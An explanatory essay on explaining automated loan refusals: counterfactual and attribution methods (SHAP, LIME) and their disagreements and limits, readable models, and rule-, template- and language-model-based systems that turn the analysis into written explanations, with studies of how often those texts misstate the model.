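A counterfactual search starts with the outcome that the applicant wanted and looks for the smallest change that would have produced it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell express the search as

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

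where *x* is the real application, *x′* the altered one, *y′* the desired output and *d* the distance between the two applications. The program repeatedly adjusts *x′* and increases λ, which makes missing the target more and more costly, until the output is close enough to *y′*. This finds the point at which the refusal turns into an approval. The loan table cannot show that point, because it only tests a complete switch from heavy to ordinary debt.

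The distance measure has to put euros and late payments on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by how far people in the data typically are from that feature's median, then add up the results. Suppose the applicant could get the loan by owing 6,000 euros less or by having two fewer late payments. If customers' debts typically differ from the median by 4,000 euros, the first change has a distance of 1.5. If their number of late payments typically differs from the median by one, the second has a distance of 2, so the program recommends reducing the debt. This measure also tends to favor changing only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

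A poorly chosen distance measure can produce nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With a plain distance measure, one counterfactual required an earlier grade average of −1.6. With the adjusted measure, the search changed the exam score instead of earlier grades, but for black students it also changed their race. According to one counterfactual, a student would have had an average predicted grade if their exam score had been 33.5 and they "were 'white'". This is useless as advice, but it is strong evidence that the model relied on race.

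The search changes each feature as if the others could stay the same. In the loan table, an applicant with no late payments and long employment has a risk of 26%. But if they can only pay on time by moving to a better-paid job, they lose their long employment. With heavy debt alone, their risk is then 38%, and the bank refuses them again. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out such connections because accurate models of cause and effect are hard to build, and someone who only wants to check their file for errors doesn't need one. They recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which would help here if at least one is achievable.

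### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-one of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on several models and four datasets. They measured whether two methods identified the same top features, ranked them in the same order and matched on whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. The methods often disagreed, more so on the German Credit dataset than on a set of criminal records with only seven features. Disagreement also tended to be at least as strong for a neural network as for a simpler model. When the researchers showed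 practitioners conflicting explanations, 86% of responses indicated that they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. LIME measures how the output changes near a case, and SHAP measures how a case differs from a reference, so their numbers need not match. All but one of the interviewees accepted this, but they still wanted the methods to agree on which features mattered most. Even that may be unrealistic, since changing the reference applicant in the loan example was enough to remove debt from the explanation. The risk is that a bank can try several defensible methods and send the applicant whichever explanation suits the bank.

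Random sampling causes further differences. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME when a model received numbers such as age in bands instead of as exact values. For the same case, LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. The paper warns that this noise may have hidden a real effect of the banding on LIME, which had appeared less sensitive to it. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) reports that credit scoring researchers have found both methods less stable when the classes in the data are more unequal in size, which matters to banks because most borrowers repay.

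*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. The loan officer would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Companies can also manipulate these methods on purpose. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone who wants to hide a model's bias can make both methods produce explanations that look harmless. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that better engineering cannot remove this weakness, because such methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. It concludes that an audit based on them can reveal some unfairness but cannot certify that a model is fair. A regulator who suspects deception would need access to the model itself.

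### What attributions cannot show

"Debt: +20" does not mean that owing a little less would lower an applicant's estimated risk, though the applicant will probably read it that way. Suppose a model's risk estimate rises steeply up to 8,000 euros of debt and then falls slightly, because people with very large debts had already passed other lenders' checks. An applicant who owes 12,000 euros gets a large positive attribution compared with someone who owes 3,000, but paying off 1,000 would raise their estimated risk.

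*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind. It covers methods, such as SHAP, whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, and that treat each feature separately when the model does so. If the model could be any of a fairly rich class, such as neural networks, then models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant can share the same attribution, whatever that attribution is. So someone who sees only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than a random guess at whether raising a feature raises the output, or whether the feature matters there at all. The theorem does not apply to linear models, where attributions answer these questions correctly.

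A theorem about all possible models might not matter much for the models people use. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval, and tested how well attributions could be used to answer these two questions. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets but also failed in many cases.

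The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. In one of their examples, reliably detecting whether a model responds to any of ten features takes about 20,000 runs. This is practical for many models. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, used 5,000 runs to explain a prediction by a model of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. This is also a good argument for counterfactual explanations, which rely on the same kind of test.

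An attribution of zero can also mislead, because effects can cancel out, as *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes. Suppose holding a credit card lowers the estimated risk by 6 points for someone with ordinary debt and raises it by 6 for someone with heavy debt. Compared with a reference applicant who has ordinary debt and no card, a cardholder with heavy debt gets an attribution of zero for the card. Yet giving up the card would reduce their estimated risk by 6 points. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs other small models with misleading SHAP scores, one with only two features, and notes that SHAP is becoming more popular anyway. These cases prove that the problem can occur, but they are little evidence of how often it does.

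Researchers have better evidence of how often a related problem occurs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied rankings of features that carry much the same information, such as an applicant's income and their debt relative to income. They proved that a ranking of such features cannot at once match the model, stay the same when the bank retrains the model, and put every feature in order. Small random differences in training can lead two equally accurate models to rely on different features in the pair. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

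One proposed solution is to train at least 25 models, average their attributions, and report a tie when the data can't show which of two features matters more. The average is stable, but it describes the whole group of models, and the bank used only one of them to refuse the applicant. If income was the main factor in that model, a notice giving income as the main reason is accurate, even if the main factor in next month's version would have been debt. The bank could also make the average faithful to the decision by using all the models to decide.

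### The model is not the world

Even a perfect attribution describes only the model. In *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal discuss a model that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. It had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk, which surprised doctors, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The model probably learned this because asthma patients had been getting prompt, aggressive treatment. A correct attribution would show that asthma counted in the patient's favour, and a hospital that took this as medical fact might send the patient home.

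Wachter and colleagues make the same point about their counterfactuals, which describe what the model "believes", whether or not it is true. They compare this to trusting someone for being a Capricorn. The trust would indeed be lower if that person had a different star sign, but this is not evidence for astrology.

### Models that people can read

Some researchers would avoid most of these difficulties by not using black-box models for important decisions. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, the bank could use the explanation instead of the model. Even if an explanation is right for 90% of applicants, an applicant has no way to tell whether it is right for them.

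Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is secret. A model with three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts none. A defendant can check this model by hand, and having fewer inputs also reduces the chance of clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms with 130 inputs will contain a mistake.

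Readable models can be more complex than this. Weld and Bansal describe additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature and can include terms for pairs of features. The pneumonia model was additive, so doctors could see the asthma term and set it to zero. An additive model for our loan example could start at 20 points and add 18 for heavy debt, 9 for late payments and another 12 for both. It would subtract 6 for long employment, and another 6 if the person also has heavy debt. This model matches seven of the eight rows in the table exactly, but gives our applicant 47% instead of 44%.

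Such a model shows exactly what the software calculated. The main reason for the decision may still not be entirely clear, because the 12 points for having both debt and late payments belong to neither one alone. A bank that has to list its principal reasons must still divide those points between the two, and the Shapley value is one way to do so.

Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features, like those in a loan file. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to understand the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy more than any choice of method.

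More recent results partly support this. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports that in credit-scoring benchmark studies over the past decade, large collections of decision trees consistently beat logistic regression, a simple formula, by a margin that is "material but not overwhelming". A bank with a million loans might well want that margin. The gap also depends heavily on the data. In *XNNTab* (2025), the best black-box model scored 0.716 out of 1 on one dataset, and logistic regression scored 0.701. On another, the best black-box model scored 0.638, and the better of two simple readable models scored 0.448. A neural network that the paper classes as fully interpretable scored 0.634 there, so a large gap between black boxes and simple models does not always mean that a black box is necessary. Weld and Bansal think black boxes are still clearly better for text, sound and images,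 where a model may have millions of features.

Readable models also take more work to build. Rudin admits that finding the best short set of rules is a hard computational problem and that many organisations lack staff who can do it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. Rudin adds that a company cannot easily charge for each use of three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate a readable one would be. In lending, that would at least show what the bank gains in return for giving applicants a less certain explanation.

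### Rules written in English

*It's 2025* (Baker, 2025) takes readable models furthest by writing the whole model in ordinary language. In its method, Narrative Learning, one large language model writes rules for sorting cases into two groups, and a cheaper one applies them to each case. The first model is then given the scores and some of the right and wrong answers, and it rewrites the rules until the results stop improving. The final system takes a majority vote among three sets of rules. Because the text is the model, nobody has to derive an explanation afterwards, which avoids the errors that putting numbers into words could add.

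Language models already contain a lot of information about famous datasets, so Baker disguised the data, presenting Titanic passengers as medical patients and a corrected version of the German Credit records as data about coral reefs. Narrative Learning beat seven simple or readable baselines on five of six datasets. On the Titanic data, it was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the best baseline.

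The exception was the credit data, where it was right 68.1% of the time, slightly worse than the 69.1% from always guessing the more common outcome. The best readable method reached only 71.0%, so these records are hard to predict. Baker used language models available by mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

People also cannot always follow rules written in English. Some of the rule sets that Baker prints are short and exact, with clear limits for age and fare. Another gives the fare a weight of 40% and calls for an "adaptive sigmoid function with enhanced sensitivity", without defining it. A person could not apply that rule by hand. The language model that applies it has to interpret the words, and nobody can read how it does so.

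## How is the analysis turned into a written explanation?

The analysis of our refused loan gave three attributions: +20 points for debt, +14 for late payments and −10 for long employment. A program then has to put these numbers into words. Some programs can only reprint rules or fill the blanks in prepared sentences, while a large language model can write almost anything. A program with more freedom usually requires less work from people in advance, but it can also more easily make claims that the analysis does not support.

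### Printing the rules

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, identified the bacteria causing a patient's infection and recommended drugs. It used rules that its developers had collected from experts. According to one rule, if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*. To apply its rules, MYCIN asked the doctor questions about the patient, and the doctor could ask questions back.

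*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation with the program MYCIN. MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It says it has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. It then prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN goes up a level and replies that it needs the category to identify the organism.

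HOW works in the other direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, MYCIN identifies the rule that led to this conclusion and states how certain the conclusion is. When the doctor asks about the stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

MYCIN could translate any rule into English, including new ones, because its developers built every rule from a library of 60 components, each with its own English template. It also kept a "history tree" during the consultation. For each goal, the tree recorded which question MYCIN had asked or which rules it had tried, and why a rule had failed. This let MYCIN explain why it had *not* reached a particular conclusion, by reporting why the rules that could have led there had failed.

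This is close to the understandable audit trail that Lohr wanted. The explanation carries very little risk of invented content, because the doctor reads a translation of the rule the program used. Nearly all the work goes into the rules, which experts have to supply and developers have to encode.

But a rule does not always give a good reason for a conclusion. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that MYCIN's links between data and diagnoses condense deeper models of disease, and that only those models can justify the links. The rule about hospital infections, for example, leaves out why it matters where the patient fell ill. When researchers reused MYCIN's explanations in GUIDON, a teaching program, they were surprised by how little the explanations achieved.

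A bank could explain some refusals the way MYCIN did. If the bank has a fixed rule against recent late payments, the letter can state the rule and the date of the late payment. A short list of rules like Rudin's would work too. But a model made of a thousand decision trees has no single rule to print, so the letter has to rely on attributions or counterfactuals.

### Quill's angles

Templates give the program more freedom. Someone writes sentences in advance, leaving blanks for the details, and the program decides which sentences to use and fills in the blanks.

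The company Narrative Science described its method in a family of patents that goes back to 2010. One of them, *System and method for using data and angles* (Birnbaum, Hammond and colleagues, 2017), explains how a program can choose what to write about. The patent's claims do not mention Quill, so they are better evidence of the company's general approach than of the details of that product.

The program stores a collection of "angles", which are possible ways to characterise the data, and each angle has a test. For a baseball game, one angle might be a comeback, and the test might check whether the winning team was behind late in the game. The program runs all the tests and keeps the angles that fit. It ranks these by importance and can drop the less important ones to suit the length and focus of the story. Each angle also lists the points that support it. The program matches these points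 with facts from the data and passes them to routines that write the phrases. In one version the angles contain no text, so the choice of what to write is separate from the wording.

According to Harvard's *Narrative Science, the Automated Journalism Startup*, the company employed trained journalists as "meta-writers", who used templates suited to each subject, such as sports or finance, to turn the analysis into prose.

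The same technique could shape our applicant's letter. The program could use an angle called "a strength, but not enough" only when the bank refuses someone with at least one favourable attribution. Our applicant meets this condition, so the letter could begin with their long employment and then explain what outweighed it. This would give the letter a simple plot without using a language model.

### CrystalCandle's templates

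LinkedIn sells employers "job slots" for advertising vacancies. It uses a model with over 100 features to estimate how likely each customer is to buy more slots when their contract comes up for renewal. For one customer, the raw result was a score of 0.85 and a list that began with "paid_job_s4: 0.030" and "job_view_s4: 0.013". *CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021) describes a system that turns such results into sentences that sales staff can use. The system writes these sentences from templates rather than with a neural network, because a network needs examples to learn from, and sales staff rarely write down how they reached a decision about a customer.

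CrystalCandle has four components:

1. The Model Importer converts the output of different machine learning platforms into one format. This contains every customer's features and score, and the model itself if it is available.
2. The Model Interpreter runs an attribution method, such as LIME or SHAP, and ranks the features for each customer.
3. The Narrative Generator fills in the templates and selects the most important sentences.
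4. The Narrative Exporter formats the result for emails, dashboards or the software that the sales staff use.

The Narrative Generator needs information about what the features mean and which belong together. The model's owners supply it by arranging the features in four layers. The first layer is the features themselves. The second groups features that belong in one sentence, such as the number of views per job two months ago and the number last month. The third groups sentences that give nearly the same information, such as one about views per job and one about viewers per job. The fourth groups sentences into paragraphs, for example all those about how well the customer's advertisements are performing. The original design had only the first two layers. Yang and colleagues added the others because users kept asking for less repetition and for connected paragraphs.

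One template reads "{name} changed from {previous value} to {current value} ({percent change}%) in the last month", though the exact labels in the blanks may differ. If views per job rose from 200 to 300, the program divides the increase of 100 by the original 200 and writes "Views per job changed from 200 to 300 (+50%) in the last month." The same template works for applicants per job. A purchase needs a different template, which gives the quantity and the price.

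Since every group of features produces a sentence, the program has to decide which sentences matter. It gives each sentence the largest attribution of any feature in it. Yang and colleagues work through an example:

| Feature | Attribution | Sentence | Sentence's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of job slots bought | 0.3 | Job slots | 0.4 |
| Price paid | 0.4 | Job slots | 0.4 |
| Views per job, two months ago | 0.2 | Views per job | 0.6 |
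| Views per job, last month | 0.6 | Views per job | 0.6 |
| Viewers per job, two months ago | 0.3 | Viewers per job | 0.3 |
| Viewers per job, last month | 0.2 | Viewers per job | 0.3 |

The third layer puts views and viewers in the same group, so the program keeps only the higher-scoring sentence, which is about views. The salesperson reads about views per job first and job slots second.

The attributions determine which sentences appear, but the sentences only report facts about the customer. They don't mention how much each fact affected the score, or in which direction. They may also suggest the wrong reason. In the table, last month's views have a much larger attribution than those of the month before. The score may depend mainly on last month's high number, in which case a customer with 300 views in both months would have got a similar score. The numbers in the sentence are correct,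 but it presents the *increase* as the reason because whoever wrote the template thought an increase was worth reporting.

The model's owners can also adjust what readers see. They can multiply a feature's attribution by a weight between 0 and 1, so that features that predict well but mean little to sales staff move down the list. They can hide changes below a threshold, such as a rise in views of 10% or less. They can add facts that the model never used, such as the website a customer visits most, as long as the sentence also contains a feature of the model. These adjustments are reasonable for a sales tip, but Yang and colleagues also suggest using CrystalCandle to give rejected credit card applicants the main reasons for their rejection. A lender could then keep an embarrassing feature out of the letter by giving it a low weight, which would defeat the purpose of Regulation B.

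Templates take a lot of work at first, because people have to design the layers, write the sentences and translate them into code. Sales staff also found some of the early wording confusing. For example, "Distinct countries of job posts changed value" could refer to the countries where viewers lived or where advertisers were looking for staff. LinkedIn's data scientists held several working sessions with the sales staff to fix such problems. For the next product, they could reuse over 80% of the templates, which cut the preparation time by more than half. By the end of 2020, the system was serving more than 5,000 sales representatives, so the labour per explanation was small.

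For our applicant, the bank could use the template "Your {feature} {raised or lowered} the estimate by {number} points". The letter might read:

> We refused your application because your estimated risk of default is 44% and our limit is 35%. Our reference applicant has an estimated risk of 20%. Compared with that applicant, your debt raised your estimate by 20 percentage points, your late payments raised it by 14, and your length of employment lowered it by 10.

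A second template could add that the risk would have been 23% with ordinary debt, and that the bank would then have approved the loan. The letter is dull, but anyone with access to the model can check every statement in it.

A carelessly worded template can still mislead, and it misleads every reader in the same way. Cedro and Martens quote an explanation from TalkToModel, a template-based system, about the 22-year-old applicant whom the model rated a good credit risk. According to the explanation, the size of the loan "has a positive influence on the prediction". The attribution is positive, but it pushes the prediction towards *bad* credit risk. Most readers would wrongly conclude that asking for 3,632 euros had helped the applicant.

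### Reasons borrowed from people

Another approach is to train a system on the reasons people give. Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues did this in *Rationalization* (2018), two years after Riedl had proposed that AI systems explain themselves through stories. They used Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. People played the game and said aloud why they made their moves. The researchers matched each remark with the move and the state of the game, then trained a neural network on these examples. It learned to translate a situation and a move into a remark, much as translation software learns from pairs of sentences in two languages.

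A separate program then played Frogger, and the network supplied reasons for its moves. If the frog stood still beside the road, the network might produce a remark about waiting for a gap in the traffic, because people had said similar things in similar situations.

That remark may not describe the computation behind the move. The game-playing program had learned by trial and error which moves tend to lead to a good score, and it may contain nothing that corresponds to waiting for a gap. Ehsan, Riedl and colleagues were open about this, defining rationalisation as explaining a system's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". Rationalisation can help someone watching a robot keep track of what it is doing, and it is fast enough to use in real time.

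A network trained on human explanations would be a poor way to explain a refused loan. Suppose a bank trained one on the notes of loan officers, who often wrote "unstable income" when they refused people with late payments. The network would probably write the same about our applicant, even if the model that refused the loan didn't use income. The main work is collecting human reasons for each new kind of decision. The risk that the network invents a reason is high because it learns from people who were explaining their own decisions, not the model's.

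### Stories from a language model

A large language model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, so it doesn't need templates or a collection of reasons for each task. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* introduced XAIstories, which uses a large language model to write up the analysis from a conventional method.

For a case like our loan, the software first runs the black-box model and calculates the SHAP values. It then assembles a prompt that describes the data, the meaning of each feature and how SHAP works. The prompt also includes a table of every feature's value and attribution, the model's prediction, and whether that prediction was correct. (A bank would not have this last item for a refused applicant, since it never finds out whether they would have repaid.) The prompt ends with an instruction for the language model, GPT-4, to write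 a plausible, fluent story about why the black-box model could have made this prediction. The story should focus on the largest attributions, end with a summary and run to at most eight sentences.

Cedro and Martens print an extended version of the XAIstories prompt. The language model must interpret why each feature counted as it did, and the prompt includes the instruction "Try to introduce external knowledge that you might have." The model may not quote the attributions. It is therefore asked for reasons that are not in the analysis, and its story lacks the numbers that would help a reader check it.

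An invented example shows the kind of text that our applicant might receive:

> The applicant's heavy debt was the main reason for the refusal, since repayments probably already take up much of their income. Several recent late payments also counted against them, because they suggest that the applicant has begun to struggle. Many years in the same job counted in the applicant's favour because they suggest a steady income, but this did not outweigh the other risks.

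This is more pleasant to read than the template letter. The order of the factors, their directions and the outcome match the attributions. But the attributions don't include the three reasons it gives, about repayments, struggling and a steady income. The model in our example doesn't use income, and the late payments may have been the employer's fault. The applicant can't tell which parts came from the analysis.

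Language models can also get plain facts wrong. In one published XAIstories example, an unemployed 27-year-old with an overdrawn account was refused a loan of 750 Deutschmarks for education. GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lives in "their own house", although the table in the prompt lists them as renting. The researchers used the first answer GPT-4 gave. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but that doesn't help with the reasons they are prompted to supply.

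XAIstories can also start from a counterfactual. To explain why a program had mislabelled a picture, the researchers blurred each part of the picture separately and checked whether the label changed. One program had labelled a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud was enough to change its answer. The researchers gave GPT-4 this result and a description of the picture, and it wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. This may be right, but it is GPT-4's guess, because the test showed only that the cloud affected the label.

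To produce the explanations, the bank only has to describe its data and write one prompt. Responses to the researchers' surveys were mostly favourable, though one data scientist objected that the stories were "postulating beyond the facts".

### A narrator and a grader

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) gives the language model a narrower task. It splits the system into a narrator, which writes the text, and a grader, which checks it. The narrator receives a short description of what the model predicts and a list with the name, value and attribution of each important feature. Its only instruction is to turn this list into readable text. In an example about house prices, the narrator writes that 2,090 square feet of living space raised the predicted price by about $16,400, and that a second floor of 983 square feet added about $16,200. For our applicant, the result might be: "Heavy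 debt raised the estimated risk by 20 points and late payments by 14, while long employment lowered it by 10."

Users can set the style by writing three to five sample explanations. The grader, a separate call to a language model, scores the narrator's text on accuracy, completeness and fluency (here, how closely its style matches the samples). A formula scores conciseness by counting words. If a text scores too low, the system can show the original chart instead.

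The researchers tested the accuracy check on 50 texts that people had labelled. It caught 15 of the 16 inaccurate texts and wrongly rejected one of the 34 accurate ones. It was less reliable on new subjects. It gave one set of texts about malware in PDF files an accuracy score of zero, apparently because the texts used words such as "larger" and it had no information about typical file sizes. It also wrongly rejected accurate texts about poisonous mushrooms.

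Giving the narrator samples made its writing more fluent and concise but less accurate. Without any, it scored 4 out of 4 for accuracy, but only 2.5 for fluency and 0.9 for conciseness. With five handwritten samples, fluency rose to 3.6 and conciseness to 3.7, while accuracy fell to 3.1, though some of that fall may come from the grader's mistakes. The best overall result came from using one handwritten sample and three that the software had generated and the grader had approved, which brought accuracy back up to 3.8.

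The narrator can also learn to embellish from people's samples. Zytek and colleagues suggest a sample that credits a high house price to a "prime location in Ocean View", although the analysis gives only the neighbourhood's name and its attribution. Writing and grading one text cost about 0.4 US cents, so a bank's main expense would be staff time spent writing good samples and checking the grader.

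### Different texts for different readers

XstrAI, a system from August 2026, writes a different explanation for each audience. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues tested it in *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) on models that predict diabetes and strokes. It wrote versions for patients, clinicians and data scientists, all based on the same "explanation card", which the language models cannot change. The card contains the prediction, the features, their SHAP values and limits on what the text may claim, such as a ban on medical advice.

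Three language model agents then work on each version. The framer plans the order, tone and necessary warnings. The narrator writes the text from the card and the plan. The reviewer checks whether the text matches the card and suits the reader. If it finds a problem, it sends the text back to the framer, the narrator or both, up to twice. In one case, the narrator had listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction, although both had counted against that prediction. The reviewer flagged the error for correction.

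However, the texts for patients deliberately change the order of importance. On average, they move features that a patient can do something about, such as weight, up by 0.6 places and features such as age down by 0.3. They also leave out the patient's measurements. Another language model read the finished texts and found that those for clinicians and data scientists matched the direction of the attributions almost perfectly, but those for patients did so only 70% of the time. A simpler system that asked a language model to write for patients scored 99%, so plain language alone does not explain the lower score. The 70% figure does not distinguish between texts that had a direction wrong and texts that were just vague.

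In lending, a text like this could help an applicant plan. If a bank refused a loan mainly because the applicant had only recently moved to their current address, a letter that began with their debt would direct them to something they could change. But if they wanted to contest the decision, the letter would mislead them about what mattered most. The bank would have to decide which purpose the letter serves, or perhaps send two letters.

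The system needs no templates, but someone has to define the card, the audiences and the reviewer's criteria. Each text takes up to nine calls to a language model. The reviewer is also a language model, so it reduces the risk of invented content but does not remove it. Musicco and colleagues used different models for writing and reviewing, so that the reviewer would not favour text from its own model family.

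### What turns a list into a narrative

All these systems produce ordinary language, but not all produce what Cedro and Martens call a narrative. They turned their four properties of a narrative into rules that anyone can add to a prompt. Among other things, the rules require connecting words, active verbs, the causes behind the prediction, and a beginning, middle and end.

They also proposed seven automatic measures of how well a text meets these standards. Most of them rely on perplexity, which is higher the less well a language model can predict the words of a text. One measure tests whether the order of the sentences matters, by shuffling them and calculating

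$$\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{shuffled}}-\text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}$$

where PPL is the perplexity. For their example of the 22-year-old applicant, shuffling the narrative raised its perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89, an increase of 52%. Shuffling the plain description raised it from 4.65 to 6.49, or 40%. The difference is in the expected direction, but it isn't large.

Five other measures look at how quickly a text becomes easier to predict as it goes on. The researchers calculate the perplexity of the first sentence, then of the first two together, and so on, and fit the curve

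$$P(k)=A\,r^k+C$$

where *P(k)* is the perplexity of the first *k* sentences. *C* is the level at which the curve flattens out, *A* sets how far above that level it starts, and a smaller *r* means a faster fall. A repetitive list also becomes predictable quickly, so each measure divides *r* by the square of something that narratives should have more of. This is the share of distinct word pairs in one measure, and the share of connecting words, cause-and-effect phrases, distinct words or verbs in the others. A lower result counts as more narrative. In the example, *r* is 0.15 for the narrative and 0.13 for the description, but after the division by distinct word pairs the narrative scores 0.18 and the description 0.33.

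The last measure is the squared share of distinct word pairs divided by the logarithm of the perplexity, and higher scores are better. The narrative scores 0.31 and the description scores 0.25.

These measures capture style, and at least some of them are fairly easy to game. To show that older measures are inadequate, Cedro and Martens wrote a meaningless text with sentences such as "Thus, the model works, and the final decision stands." By their own figures, this text would score 0.31 on the last measure, the same as the real narrative. The measure for causes has a similar weakness, since it counts 19 words and phrases such as "because" and "therefore". The narrative about the 22-year-old contains three of them ("in turn", "as a result" and "therefore"), and the description contains none. A writer could improve the score by adding "therefore" to a sentence that explains nothing.

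The researchers compared several systems on six datasets, using GPT-4.1 to write the texts for those that need a language model. XAIstories and a version of it with the four rules ranked best, and TalkToModel ranked among the worst. Part of the gap arose because TalkToModel and the original Explingo write a single sentence. Six of the seven measures could not be calculated for them, so the researchers put them in last place. Adding the rules made little difference to XAIstories, which is already prompted to write a story.

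A high rank also does not mean that the story is right, because none of the seven measures compares the text with the attributions. In the printed example, the XAIstories text says that the size of the 22-year-old's loan "may signal confidence in repayment ability", although its size had counted against her. Cedro and Martens also did not test on a large group of readers whether higher scores go with better understanding.

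The rule about causes is also hard to follow honestly. The attributions don't show why the credit model learned to favour 22-year-olds, so if a program must give a cause from those numbers alone, that cause will be a guess.

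## Does the written explanation match the model?

Producing a written explanation takes two steps, and either can go wrong. An attribution method turns the model's behaviour into numbers, and then a program turns the numbers into prose. The numbers may misrepresent the model, for example because of the analyst's choice of reference applicant. The prose may also contradict the numbers, which is easier to test because researchers can compare the two directly. Most tests of written explanations therefore assume the SHAP values are correct and check only whether the text agrees with them.

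The attributions for our applicant were +20 points for debt, +14 for late payments and −10 for long employment. Suppose the bank's letter reads:

> Your debt and late payments were the main reasons for our decision. We were also concerned that you have spent many years in the same job, which may limit your chances of a higher income.

The second sentence reads well but is wrong. Long employment lowered the estimate to 44%. With an average length of employment, it would have been 59%. An applicant who believed the letter might change jobs before applying again and lose the one thing in their favour. The same error can be harder to spot in a list, as when a letter gives "your debt, late payments and employment history" as the reasons. The reviewer caught an error of this type in the stroke example from Musicco and colleagues.

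### Reading the story back

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, developed a way to find such errors automatically:

1. A language model writes a story from a table of the four features with the largest attributions. The table gives each feature's attribution, its value for this person and its average value.
2. A second language model reads the story without seeing the attributions. For each feature in the story, it records how important the story makes it (its rank), whether the story has it raising or lowering the prediction (its sign), and its value, if the story gives one.
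3. Ordinary code compares these records with the original table.

The letter above gets every rank right but only two of its three signs. If it had put late payments before debt, that one swap would have made two ranks wrong, so rank scores make stories look somewhat worse than they are.

The researchers tested four language models on 60 cases from three datasets, which covered football awards, school results and German Credit. They also wrote stories for the same cases themselves. The table gives the share of wrong statements, with the range over four runs:

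| Writer | Wrong rank | Wrong sign | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.5–9.6% | 1.3–1.7% | 1.3–3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.2–12.1% | 1.2–1.7% | 1.6–1.8% |
| Mistral Large | 13.3–16.2% | 0.4–1.7% | 1.1–1.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 17.1–18.0% | 3.8% | 0–0.6% |
| The researchers | 3.4–6.4% | 2.5–2.9% | 4.6–6.7% |

Three of the four models made fewer sign errors than the researchers did. But the error rates are per feature, and each story covers four features. If 1.5% of signs are wrong, up to 6% of stories contain a reversed factor, and a large bank would send many letters with that error.

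The results also depended on detailed instructions. With a shorter prompt that contained the same data, the models got between 77% and 92% of signs right, compared with 96% to 99% with the detailed prompt.

The second language model, GPT-4o, can also misread a story. To test this, the researchers shuffled the attributions in 60 tables and had stories written from them. GPT-4o flagged all 60. It also flagged 8 of the 60 stories that the researchers had written, and 7 of those did contain a mistake or an ambiguous statement. This is a good result, but shuffling a table usually puts several errors into a story, and GPT-4o only had to find one, so the test is weaker evidence that it would catch a single reversed factor in an otherwise correct letter.

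### When the numbers look implausible

The researchers then gave the language models deliberately wrong tables. They reversed the order of the four features and flipped every sign, so a table might show that scoring five goals had reduced a team's chances of the award. A model that followed its table would almost never have agreed with the original signs. But between 15% and 31% of the signs in the stories matched the originals, and on the credit data 21% to 40% did. The models had apparently changed implausible signs back to plausible ones.

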